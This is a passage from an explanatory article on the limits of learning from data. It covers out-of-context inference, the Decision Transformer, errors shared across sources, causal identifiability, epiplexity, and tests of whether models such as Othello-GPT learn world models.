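Abreu and colleagues also offer a reason why a model might learn to combine facts. A learner could memorise every two-step fact in training as a separate entry, or it could store only the single facts and a general procedure for looking up one and then the other. The second solution is simpler if the number of two-step facts in the training data exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed allowance for the procedure. A learner biased towards simple solutions will then arrive at the second one, which also works for combinations that never appeared in training.

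There were 80,000 two-step training facts and 54,500 single facts, so this argument favours the general procedure unless the procedure itself is very complex. But accuracy reached only 34%, and it rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples, rather than jumping once the procedure became the simpler solution. Real networks seem to be less biased towards simple solutions than the argument assumes, or combining two steps in one pass may be hard for them to learn.

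### Inferring a fact from scattered documents

In the two-step test, sources stated every fact the model had to combine. In other cases, a fact appears nowhere in the data, and the model has to infer it from many weak clues. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *Connecting the Dots* because developers might remove dangerous information from training data but leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

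Researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and further trained GPT-3.5 on statements of each city's distance and direction from other cities. One distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, only places the city on a circle. A second distance narrows this to at most two points, where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to identify the right one. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances, so the model could not copy a neighbour's location or match a memorised figure.

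When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models gave the right name 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five cities. The models could also use the answer to pick a food eaten in the city, giving the right one an average probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries. An untrained model given up to 200 of the training statements in its prompt essentially failed. This suggests that the trained models had worked out the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and solving the problem when asked.

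Other tasks required different kinds of inference. In one, models saw individual tosses of biased coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. The researchers could use the probabilities a model gave for the two biases to identify the coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and all 8 with GPT-4. In another task, models that had seen only inputs and outputs of a hidden function could often write its definition, at least when the function was simple.

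GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks both attempted. But results were poor for complicated structures, such as a mixture of two unnamed functions. Treutlein and colleagues also built each dataset around the facts to be inferred, whereas in ordinary text the relevant clues would be mixed with much irrelevant material.

The later paper *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simple mechanism for these results. The researchers repeated some of the tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B, whose activations they could examine. The further training often did little more than add a fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the activations at a particular layer. Training such a vector directly, with the rest of the model unchanged, also produced the surprising abilities.

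They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept and has circuits that use it for many purposes. Adding the vector moves the activations towards that concept. For example, a model trained only to make safe choices in invented scenarios could also describe itself as cautious. Several of the words most closely associated with its added vector meant "cautious" or "reduce", in English and other languages.

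On this account, a model identifies City 50337 by finding which city it already knows fits the distances. It still infers a fact that no document states from scattered evidence. But this is easier than forming a new concept, so success with Paris is weak evidence that a model could piece together something it had never represented. The mechanism is also more complicated than the hypothesis implies. The obvious candidate for the learned vectors was the difference between the activations for the code name and for the real city, but the vectors did not match it, and they varied between training runs.

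The ability also depended on how many layers Wang and colleagues trained. When they trained every layer, the model almost completely failed to identify the hidden cities and functions. Training a single layer worked better, probably because it kept the model from fitting the training examples too closely.

The hidden fact can also be the model's own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on examples of insecure code could describe their own code as insecure, although no training example described it that way.

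### Asking for a better result than the data contain

Another way to try to outperform a set of sources is to label each record with its result, then ask the trained model for a better result. In the Decision Transformer, the user sets a high target for the total reward, and after each action the program lowers the target by the reward just received.

The original experiments do not support janus's claim that this model matched the best methods after training on random behaviour. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used purely random behaviour only in simple test problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small network of points. In that problem, the model did generate optimal paths after training on random walks. For the standard movement tasks, the paper used data from policies that already had some skill.

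The researcher who corrected janus's essay cited a figure of 4% from *RvS* (2021), in which Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues trained the Decision Transformer on data from random behaviour in three simulated movement tasks. The model averaged 3.9 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. When half the data came from an expert and half from a policy about a third as good, the model averaged 100.8.

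On the random data, plain imitation without a target scored 2.9, so asking for a high reward barely helped. The best method Emmons and colleagues compared scored 10.1. It uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action instead of imitating the recorded actions. Even this score is low, so part of the problem probably lies in the data, because moving a robot's joints at random rarely produces anything like walking.

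Asking for a high reward can also lead to bad choices when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe option always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The gamble pays only 1 on average, but every reward of 10 in the data came from gambling, so a model asked for 10 will gamble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the Decision Transformer makes this mistake in a simple gambling problem even with unlimited data. It also cites a proof that such methods reliably find the best behaviour only under strict conditions, including actions with nearly predictable results and data that already cover expert behaviour.

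Even when luck plays no part, a model may fail to join the good parts of different records. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) gives an example with two routes. One reaches the goal by a detour, with a total penalty of 3. The other goes straight to the last stop before the goal but then turns the wrong way, for a total penalty of 11. Taking the first step of the second route and the last step of the first would reach the goal with a penalty of 2. A Decision Transformer asked for a penalty of 2 takes the detour, because the closest record has a penalty of 3. Q-learning finds the shorter route because it works backwards from the goal and joins the two records at the stop they share.

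Not every predictive method fails in this way. Emmons and colleagues tested a simple network on mazes in which a simulated four-legged robot had to combine parts of different recorded routes. When they gave the network the location of the goal instead of a target reward, it scored 53.5 on average, slightly more than the best Q-learning result and far above the Decision Transformer's 19.8. They suggest that a location helps the network generalise across the maze in a way that a reward does not.

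A target reward may do little more than select which demonstrations to imitate. On a task with data from one expert and one mediocre policy, Emmons and colleagues gave a similar network a range of target rewards. The network could match the performance of either policy but could not reach levels in between.

### When the sources share their errors

Pooling works when sources make different mistakes, but if most people hold the same misconception, the most likely answer is that misconception. Suppose 70% of writers give the same wrong answer to a question and 30% give the right one. A model that draws from these probabilities is right 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right only 16% of the time, and if it always gives the most likely answer it is never right. The method that raised the score of Anna, Ben and Carla's imitator from 2/3 to 3/3 makes this model worse than an average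 source.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives an exact limit for majority votes between two answers. Let S stand for whatever the voters have in common on a given question, such as a misleading textbook, and let p(S) be the probability that each voter is right given S. Once S is fixed, the voters' errors are independent. As the number of voters grows,

P(majority wrong) → P(p(S) < 1/2).

For example, voters might each be right 90% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth because of a common misconception. Each voter is then right 78% of the time overall. If the errors were independent across all the questions, a large enough vote would almost always be right. With the shared misconception, its accuracy can never rise much above 80%, however many people vote. But if the misconception only reduced each voter's accuracy on the fifth question to 60%, a large enough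 vote would still get every question right. Shared errors therefore make a large vote wrong when they make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. Otherwise, they only increase the number of voters needed.

The slowing can be severe. If γ is the correlation between any two voters, the result of n votes is about as variable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 voters are worth about 4.8 independent voters, and no number of voters is worth more than 5. This is one reason why a million pages that repeat one another may contribute little more than a few separate accounts.

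When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the vote, as it did when each simulated source knew only 20% of the facts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) distinguishes two cases in a mathematical model of several language models voting together. If the errors are scattered, the right answer is still the most common one, but if many models choose the same attractive wrong answer, it can win a majority. The paper also defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that all the models give the same wrong answer, which looking for disagreement cannot detect.

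Such errors can be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the isolated right answers may have been lucky guesses, so the 98.4% probably overstates what the models collectively knew. The votes came from finished models rather than from the sources in one model's training data, but shared errors affect a majority vote in the same way in both cases.

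A trained model can give some sources more weight than others, unlike a simple vote. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which language models absorbed more from sources that agreed with other training data than from sources that conflicted with it. This could help a model reject a popular misconception if other training data contradicts it.

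## What partial observations leave undetermined

Even when every record is accurate, some questions stay open, because two different wholes would produce exactly the same records.

Two worlds each contain three switches, and each switch is on half the time. In one world, all three switches are independent. In the other, the first two are independent, and the third is on exactly when those two differ.

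| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Probability if independent | Probability if linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| off | off | on | 1/8 | 0 |
| off | on | off | 1/8 | 0 |
| off | on | on | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| on | off | off | 1/8 | 0 |
| on | off | on | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| on | on | off | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| on | on | on | 1/8 | 0 |

Each record shows only two of the switches. In the linked world, switches 1 and 3 are both on in one possible row, with probability 1/4. In the independent world, they are both on in two rows, each with probability 1/8, for the same total of 1/4. The same holds for every other combination and every other pair, so a learner can't tell the two worlds apart from records of pairs, however many it has. Yet seeing the first two switches lets someone predict the third with certainty in the linked world, but no better than a coin toss in the independent one.

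In the earlier example of switches in a row, the records left out one pair, and an assumption filled the gap. Here the records cover all three pairs but still fit many more than two possible worlds. If the third switch follows the rule with probability q, every value of q from 0 to 1 gives the same pairs. In the independent world q is 1/2, and in the linked world it is 1. If q is 0, the third switch is on exactly when the first two match. The pairs therefore put no limit on how well the first two switches together predict the third.

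Complete records would quickly show whether the switches are linked. If the switches are independent, each complete record has an even chance of breaking the rule, so ten in a row would all fit it only about one time in a thousand. The Random-Random-XOR process, which Shai and colleagues used to look for belief states, produces exactly the triples of the linked world. Their transformer could learn the rule because its training sequences contained all three symbols.

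### Seeing a lamp on and turning it on

Even complete records can leave it unclear what would happen if someone intervened. In a certain building, lamps A and B are both on 40% of the time and both off 30% of the time. Only A is on 10% of the time, and only B is on the remaining 20%. At least three arrangements would produce these figures:

- A influences B. Someone turns A on half the time, and B then comes on with a probability of 0.8 if A is on and 0.4 if it is off.
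- B influences A. Someone turns B on 60% of the time, and A then comes on with a probability of 2/3 if B is on and 1/4 if it is off.
- A hidden timer controls both lamps, and neither affects the other.

| | A influences B | B influences A | Hidden timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is on when we see that A is on | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that B is on when we turn A on by hand | 80% | 60% | 60% |
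| Chance that A is on when we see that B is on | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that A is on when we turn B on by hand | 50% | 67% | 50% |

If B influences whether a lamp is on (A), then seeing the lamp on is normally a clue to B. Turning the lamp on by hand overrides whatever normally controls it, so the lamp being on is no longer a clue to B. Researchers write the probability of B when we observe A as P(B | A), and when we cause A ourselves as P(B | do(A)).

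Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy has three levels of questions: what tends to occur together, what would result from an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that statistical data alone cannot answer questions about interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations leave such questions underdetermined for almost all causal models, so the lamps are not an unusual case.

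*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information about cause and effect can be missing from observations. In one of the paper's examples, a coin toss sets one switch, and every other switch copies one that is already set. An observer only ever sees all the switches on or all of them off. With n switches there are nⁿ⁻¹ possible patterns of copying, which is a billion for ten switches. Turning one switch off by hand also turns off the switches that copy it, directly or through others, and leaves the rest as they were. Each pattern therefore gives a different set of results when switches are turned off this way. For ten switches, identifying the right pattern takes about 30 bits of information, none of which is in the observations.

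### What experiments, varied settings and known structure add

Ten experiments, each turning off a different switch, would reveal the whole pattern of copying. Emadi also describes a denser network of 21 switches with 100 possible connections. If the connections are random, a learner that only observes has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of correctly predicting the results of all the single-switch interventions, even with unlimited data. Ten well-chosen experiments, repeated often enough to give exact probabilities, determine all of these results.

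Experiments that set one variable at a time do not always determine what happens when two are set together. *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models* (2025) constructs two systems, each with two causes and one outcome. Both systems give the same observations, and the same results when someone sets either cause alone. But when someone turns the first cause off and the second on, the outcome never happens in one system and can happen a quarter of the time in the other.

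Emadi proves that even a complete set of experiments can leave questions about individual cases open. In a drug trial, for example, half the patients given the drug might recover, as might half of those given a placebo. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. No trial that gives each patient either the drug or a placebo can distinguish these possibilities, because it never shows the same patient's outcome under both.

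A learner that can't run experiments may still benefit from records of different settings. In a second building with the same kind of lamps, someone leaves A on 90% of the time. If B still comes on 80% of the time when A is on and 40% when it is off, this supports the view that A influences B. If B influenced A instead, the figures from the first building imply that A could be on at most two thirds of the time, so this arrangement can't explain the 90%. The argument works only if whichever lamp influences the other does so in the same way in both buildings.

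Economists call such comparisons natural experiments. A well-known one compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which had not. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one basic setting and two sufficiently different additional ones are enough to determine which variables influence which, however many variables there are. The proof relies on demanding conditions. The variables must influence each other in the same way in every setting, without cycles or hidden common causes. The random influence on each variable must be recoverable from the observed values and must differ between settings.

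Knowing the structure in advance can replace some of this evidence. If we know that A can influence B but not the reverse, and there is no timer, then the 80% from the records also holds when we turn A on by hand. Emadi shows that a known structure is enough in general if the random influences on different variables are independent and every combination of values sometimes occurs. It may not be enough if there are hidden common causes.

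Text is an unusual record because it describes many settings and also reports the results of experiments. A language model trained to predict text can therefore learn what happened when people intervened, without intervening itself. But this only helps with interventions that someone tried and wrote about, or ones similar enough to those.

### When observations determine a hidden variable

A model is identifiable if only one setting of its unknown quantities could have produced the probabilities of the observations. For example, half of a group of patients might have an illness that nobody can observe directly, and two tests for it might make independent errors, equally often in ill and healthy patients. If both tests are right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of patients. But they would also agree on 82% if the first test were perfect and the second were right 82% of the time. In both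 cases each test is positive for half the patients, so the results can't determine how accurate either test is.

A third test can resolve this. If all three are right 90% of the time, any two of them agree on 82% of patients. If the first is perfect and the other two are right 82% of the time, the first still agrees with each of the others on 82% of patients, but the second and third agree on only about 70%.

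Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give a general condition, based on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. There are r hidden classes, such as "ill" and "healthy", and three observed variables with κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible values. Within each class, the three variables are independent. The probabilities of the observations then determine the size of every class and the probabilities within it if

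min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes and three yes-or-no tests, both sides equal 6, so the condition holds. For a larger number of classes, r, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no tests are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up, so seven tests can separate eight classes.

The theorem assumes that we know the number of classes and the exact probabilities of the observations, which would take unlimited data. It has rare exceptions, such as when a test gives the same results for ill and healthy patients. It also leaves the classes unnamed, so the results don't show which group is ill. The assumption of independence within each class is usually the most fragile. If two of the tests also react to the same medicine, the classes a statistician recovers may partly reflect who took the medicine.

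*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains that when hidden variables are continuous, researchers usually aim to recover them only up to reordering and a reversible change of scale, much as one might recover a temperature without knowing whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Even this generally requires assumptions about how the observations arise.

What remains undetermined also depends on the prediction task. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked prediction tasks*, asked whether the hidden Markov model behind a sequence can be recovered from a perfect predictor of the sequence's masked parts. They proved that predicting one token from another may not be enough to recover it, even if the predictor learns to predict the second token from the first, the third from the first, and the reverse of both. These predictions depend on products of the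 model's probability tables, and different tables can have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6.

Predicting two of three consecutive tokens jointly from the remaining one does determine the tables, except for the names of the hidden states. Liu and colleagues prove this assuming that all the hidden states are equally common, that every token sometimes occurs, and that the tables lack a certain kind of mathematical redundancy. Ordinary next-token prediction provides the same information, because multiplying the probability of the second token given the first by that of the third given both gives the joint probability of the second and third given the first. But the theorem concerns a predictor built as a hidden Markov model, whose tables a researcher can read off. It doesn't imply that a transformer with equally good predictions stores the tables anywhere.

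### Two caveats about learning from text

In *Simulators*, janus compared learning from data to discovering laws of physics. One of the two problems janus raised with this comparison is that a text usually omits conditions that helped determine how it continues. An email that reads "Thursday is fine" depends on earlier messages, a calendar and perhaps a phone call. A model without these can at best give the right probabilities for the possible replies, with the missing conditions appearing as randomness.

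Unobserved factors cause more problems when they also affect what people record. A blood test may appear in a patient's file because the result was alarming or because the hospital tests everyone. Health records therefore reflect both the patient's condition and the way the hospital works. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) identifies a limit on separating the two. Under the conditions it studies, the records do not determine whether patients in the same underlying state would have the same outcomes at different hospitals.

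The other problem is that a dataset may cover only some of the possible situations. Many different rules can then fit the data equally well but give different predictions for the situations it leaves out. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a transformer trained on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts such as "abaa", which break the second rule, and checked whether its continuations would still make the numbers match.

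No training string begins with "abaa", so the loss doesn't depend on how the model continues it. On average, the model balanced the numbers of a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, compared with none before training. The researchers trained two more models with additional examples of how to continue such prompts, giving one model helpful examples and the other misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they balanced the numbers.

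Giving every possible prompt at least a small chance of occurring does not fully solve this problem. Only one set of predictions then has the lowest possible loss, but other predictors can come extremely close to it and still behave differently on rare prompts, as in Greenblatt's example of the spurious token. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about learning a task from examples in a prompt. Even when a perfect predictor of the training data would have this ability, another predictor with almost the same loss can lack it.

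### Why inductive bias has to decide

A trained network gives some answer to a question that its data leave open. The data can't explain why it gives that answer and not another, so the explanation must lie in the learner. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If W₁ and W₂ are two possible worlds and D is the data, then

P(W₁ | D) / P(W₂ | D) = [P(D | W₁) / P(D | W₂)] × [P(W₁) / P(W₂)].

When both worlds give the data the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the data leave the odds between the worlds unchanged. A learner that starts with odds of ten to one for independent switches over linked ones will have the same odds after a million records of pairs.

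Neural networks don't usually start with explicit odds, but their design and training favour some solutions over others. A learner that spreads probability as evenly as the records allow will conclude that the three switches are independent. A learner that prefers exact rules will reject independence but still have to choose whether the third switch is on when the first two differ or when they match. Neither spreading probability evenly nor preferring exact rules is right in general.

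Inductive bias can be based on evidence, however. Someone who has examined a hundred other panels of switches and found the third switch linked to the first two in 95 of them has good reason to expect the same here. Likewise, a model trained on many kinds of data can use what it learned from complete examples to fill gaps in incomplete ones. Both inferences still depend on the assumption that the new case resembles the old ones in the respect that nobody has observed.

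### Missing information and limited computation

A model may also predict badly when the data contain everything it needs. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) illustrates the difference between unpredictable data and a missed pattern with a researcher's lunches. Nobody can do better than guess if the researcher picks each meal at random from a cookbook, but a colleague who keeps guessing wrong when the meals follow a fixed rotation has missed a pattern. The paper proposes a way to estimate the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on a sequence, which researchers can compare with a model's actual loss.

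That lowest loss assumes unlimited computation. A model that can't factor 8633 still has all the information it needs, because only one pair of prime numbers has that product. But no amount of computation would help with the pairs of switches. *Observers, Symmetries, and the Hierarchy of Language Classes* (2026) uses the term "structural blindness" for cases like the switches, in which two situations look identical to an observer but require different answers.

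Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take limited computation into account when measuring what a dataset can teach. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the whole dataset. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The expected loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such an observer.

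Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity both depend on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string, for example 256 bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and find that the string contains only about 256 bits of information. If the generator is cryptographically secure, an observer with a realistic amount of time can do almost no better than treat all million bits as random. To that observer, the string has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, even though a short program produced it.

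One of the paper's experiments combines missing information with limited computation. It starts with a row of 32 random bits and applies a fixed rule four times, with each new bit depending on the old bit in the same place and its two neighbours. A language model sees the original row without its first h bits and has to predict the final row bit by bit. A model that gave even odds to every bit would have a total loss of 32 bits. With enough training, the loss fell to h bits, the lowest possible given that h bits of information were missing. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the model tried all 2ʰ possibilities for the missing bits and eliminated those that did not fit the final row as its bits appeared.

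Hiding information can also make a model learn to do something that the process generating the data never does. In another experiment, a program generated a sequence from eight symbols, using a table of probabilities to choose each symbol based on the one before. The model was given the sequence and an incomplete copy of the table. It learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program never estimated anything because it had the full table. Epiplexity was higher when the model had part of the table than when it had all or none of it, because having only part required both methods.

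The amount of computation can affect which structure a model finds, even when the data come from the same process. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict the state of a row of cells after many applications of a simple rule. With little computation, the best model predicted the final state directly, probably by learning about the larger patterns that move along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate states suddenly did better, with a much simpler program.

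Epiplexity varies widely between kinds of natural data. Among samples of a billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most and the images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was effectively random, such as the exact values of pixels. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it produces such broadly useful models, though Finzi and colleagues stress that even a large amount of structure may not be relevant to a particular task.

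Epiplexity also can't measure structure that the records leave out. Records of two switches at a time are indistinguishable from random bits in both the independent world and the linked one, where a simple rule determines the third switch from the other two. Their epiplexity is therefore close to zero in both worlds.

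## Tests of whether an accurate predictor has learned the underlying system

Accurate predictions alone don't show that a network has learned the system behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

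Researchers therefore use three other kinds of test.

| Test | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a state from the activations | The activations contain information about the state | Whether the network uses the information |
| Changing the activations to see whether behaviour follows | The predictions depend on what the researchers changed | Whether the network has the right rule for how the state changes |
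| Checking how the network extrapolates on new tasks | The network groups situations in the same way as the system does | How the network does this and, if it fails, whether the extra training is to blame |

### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to follow every change from the start of the game to know a disc's colour.

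Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of Othello games. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, and represented each of the 60 playable squares as a separate token. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. For a version trained on about 110,000 championship games, the rate was 5%.

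The researchers also trained a version on random games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain its success.

Li and colleagues then trained readouts (probes) to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear readouts, like those Shai and colleagues used to find belief states, were wrong about at least 20% of squares, only slightly better than the 27% error for an untrained network. Readouts that were small two-layer networks had an error of 1.7% on the model's best layer, compared with more than 25% on an untrained network.

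If the readout is nonlinear, the readout itself, rather than the model, may have computed the board, a problem that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this, because training could have made the list of moves easier for the readout to use without producing a board.

Later work removed most of this doubt. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear readout could recover the board. Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Because the players alternate, a direction in the activations that represents that player's discs stands for black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear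 readout for "black" would have to reverse every turn.

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Nanda and colleagues also found a linear representation of which discs each move flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

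### What a readout score is worth

Some of the board is easy to guess without following the game. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that simple features of the record, including who placed each disc but not which discs later changed colour, are enough to get 80% of squares right. A linear readout for black, white and empty squares scored 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network keeps track of the flips. Garg proposes measuring every readout on a scale between two reference points:

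U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. The floor was 81%, and the linear readout for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, more than nine tenths of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

A readout's score can also fall because the data have become less informative, even if the representation has not got worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required them to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. When Garg switched to data in which random error hid more of this variation, the R² of one readout fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The readout covered 78% of the available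 range before the switch and 82% after it, so the representation was about as good as before.

### Changing the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used its representation of the board by altering that representation. They chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the readout for that square changed. They repeated this in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included.

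Over 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it, both judged against the altered board. In another 1,000 cases, which used boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from a representation of the squares.

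The method is less precise about where the representation is. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that altering a single layer had some effect but altering several worked better, and suggests that the network builds up its representation of the board over several layers while already using it. In *MetaOthello* (2026), networks learned to play under more than one set of rules, and the researchers fitted a separate readout for each set. Some of these readouts were only moderately similar, yet altering the activations with the readout for one set of rules worked almost as well in games played under another. A successful alteration therefore doesn't prove that the researchers have found the exact direction the network uses.

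Changing one disc also tests only the step from board to legal moves, but a world model in the narrow sense includes a rule for how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that readouts can completely miss a fault in this rule. They simulated a pole hinged to a moving cart and gave a controller an exact record of the present state but a noisy rule for predicting the next one. A readout of the state still scored a perfect 1, while the controller got worse as the noise increased.

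They then tested three systems that learn an internal state and predict how actions will change it: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. They compared the future internal states each system predicted with the states it computed from what actually happened. Some versions performed their tasks well even though these predictions were poor after only a few steps. In TD-MPC2, other parts of the system had been compensating for the poor predictions. When they removed the parts trained on rewards and planned with the internal predictions alone, versions that learned from images did much worse on two of the three tasks.

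### An incoherent map of Manhattan

The 2024 study that used the Connect Four example also tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They took the starting points and destinations of real taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, and another from the routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered distances to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city.

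The shortest-route model scored very well on the usual measures. For pairs of places that had not appeared together in training, it produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear readout of its activations identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then used two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to systems with a finite number of states. The theorem implies that two states are different only if some sequence of steps is possible from one but not the other. Two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination, should therefore allow exactly the same continuations, and the compression test measures how well a model reproduces this. Routes that reach different corners should differ in at least some of their continuations, and the distinction test measures how well the model finds those differences.

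| Training data | Next turn legal | Intersection read correctly | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The random-walk model would have scored 100% on compression if the researchers had looked only one turn ahead. Its errors appeared when they followed longer continuations.

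The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The map for the random-walk model contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether random errors alone could produce such a map, the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

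A practical consequence appeared when the researchers forced detours. At each step, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn with a fixed probability, then let the model continue from there. The table gives the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
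| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route model had never trained on a journey that continued after a wrong turn, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of its collapse. The random-walk model handled detours well despite failing half the compression tests. These tests are strict because a single turn can decide the result. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the model considered possible after one of two routes, and the model failed if any of them included a turn to which it gave a probability below 1% after the other route. A model whose map is flawed by this standard can therefore still be reliable for many journeys.

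The original Othello-GPT did much better on the same tests when trained on random games. It scored 98% on compression, and at least 96% of its games remained legal at every rate of detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal move. Random games include many positions that good players avoid, which probably helps a network learn the rules.

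Part of the championship result may reflect good prediction, however. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and those moves contain clues about the players' strength. An accurate predictor of human games should use these clues, so it may correctly predict different moves from the same board. The compression test does not account for this because it assumes that the board is the only state that matters.

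### The inductive bias probe

A test of one trained model on one task doesn't show what the model would do with a new one. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe to test this. It works by training many copies of a model on small, artificial tasks:

1. The researchers decide which states the system has. For Othello, each possible board is a state.
2. They create many small datasets. In each one, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same state have the same label.
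3. They train a separate copy of the model on each dataset. For Othello, they used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
4. Each copy predicts labels for sequences that were not in its dataset.
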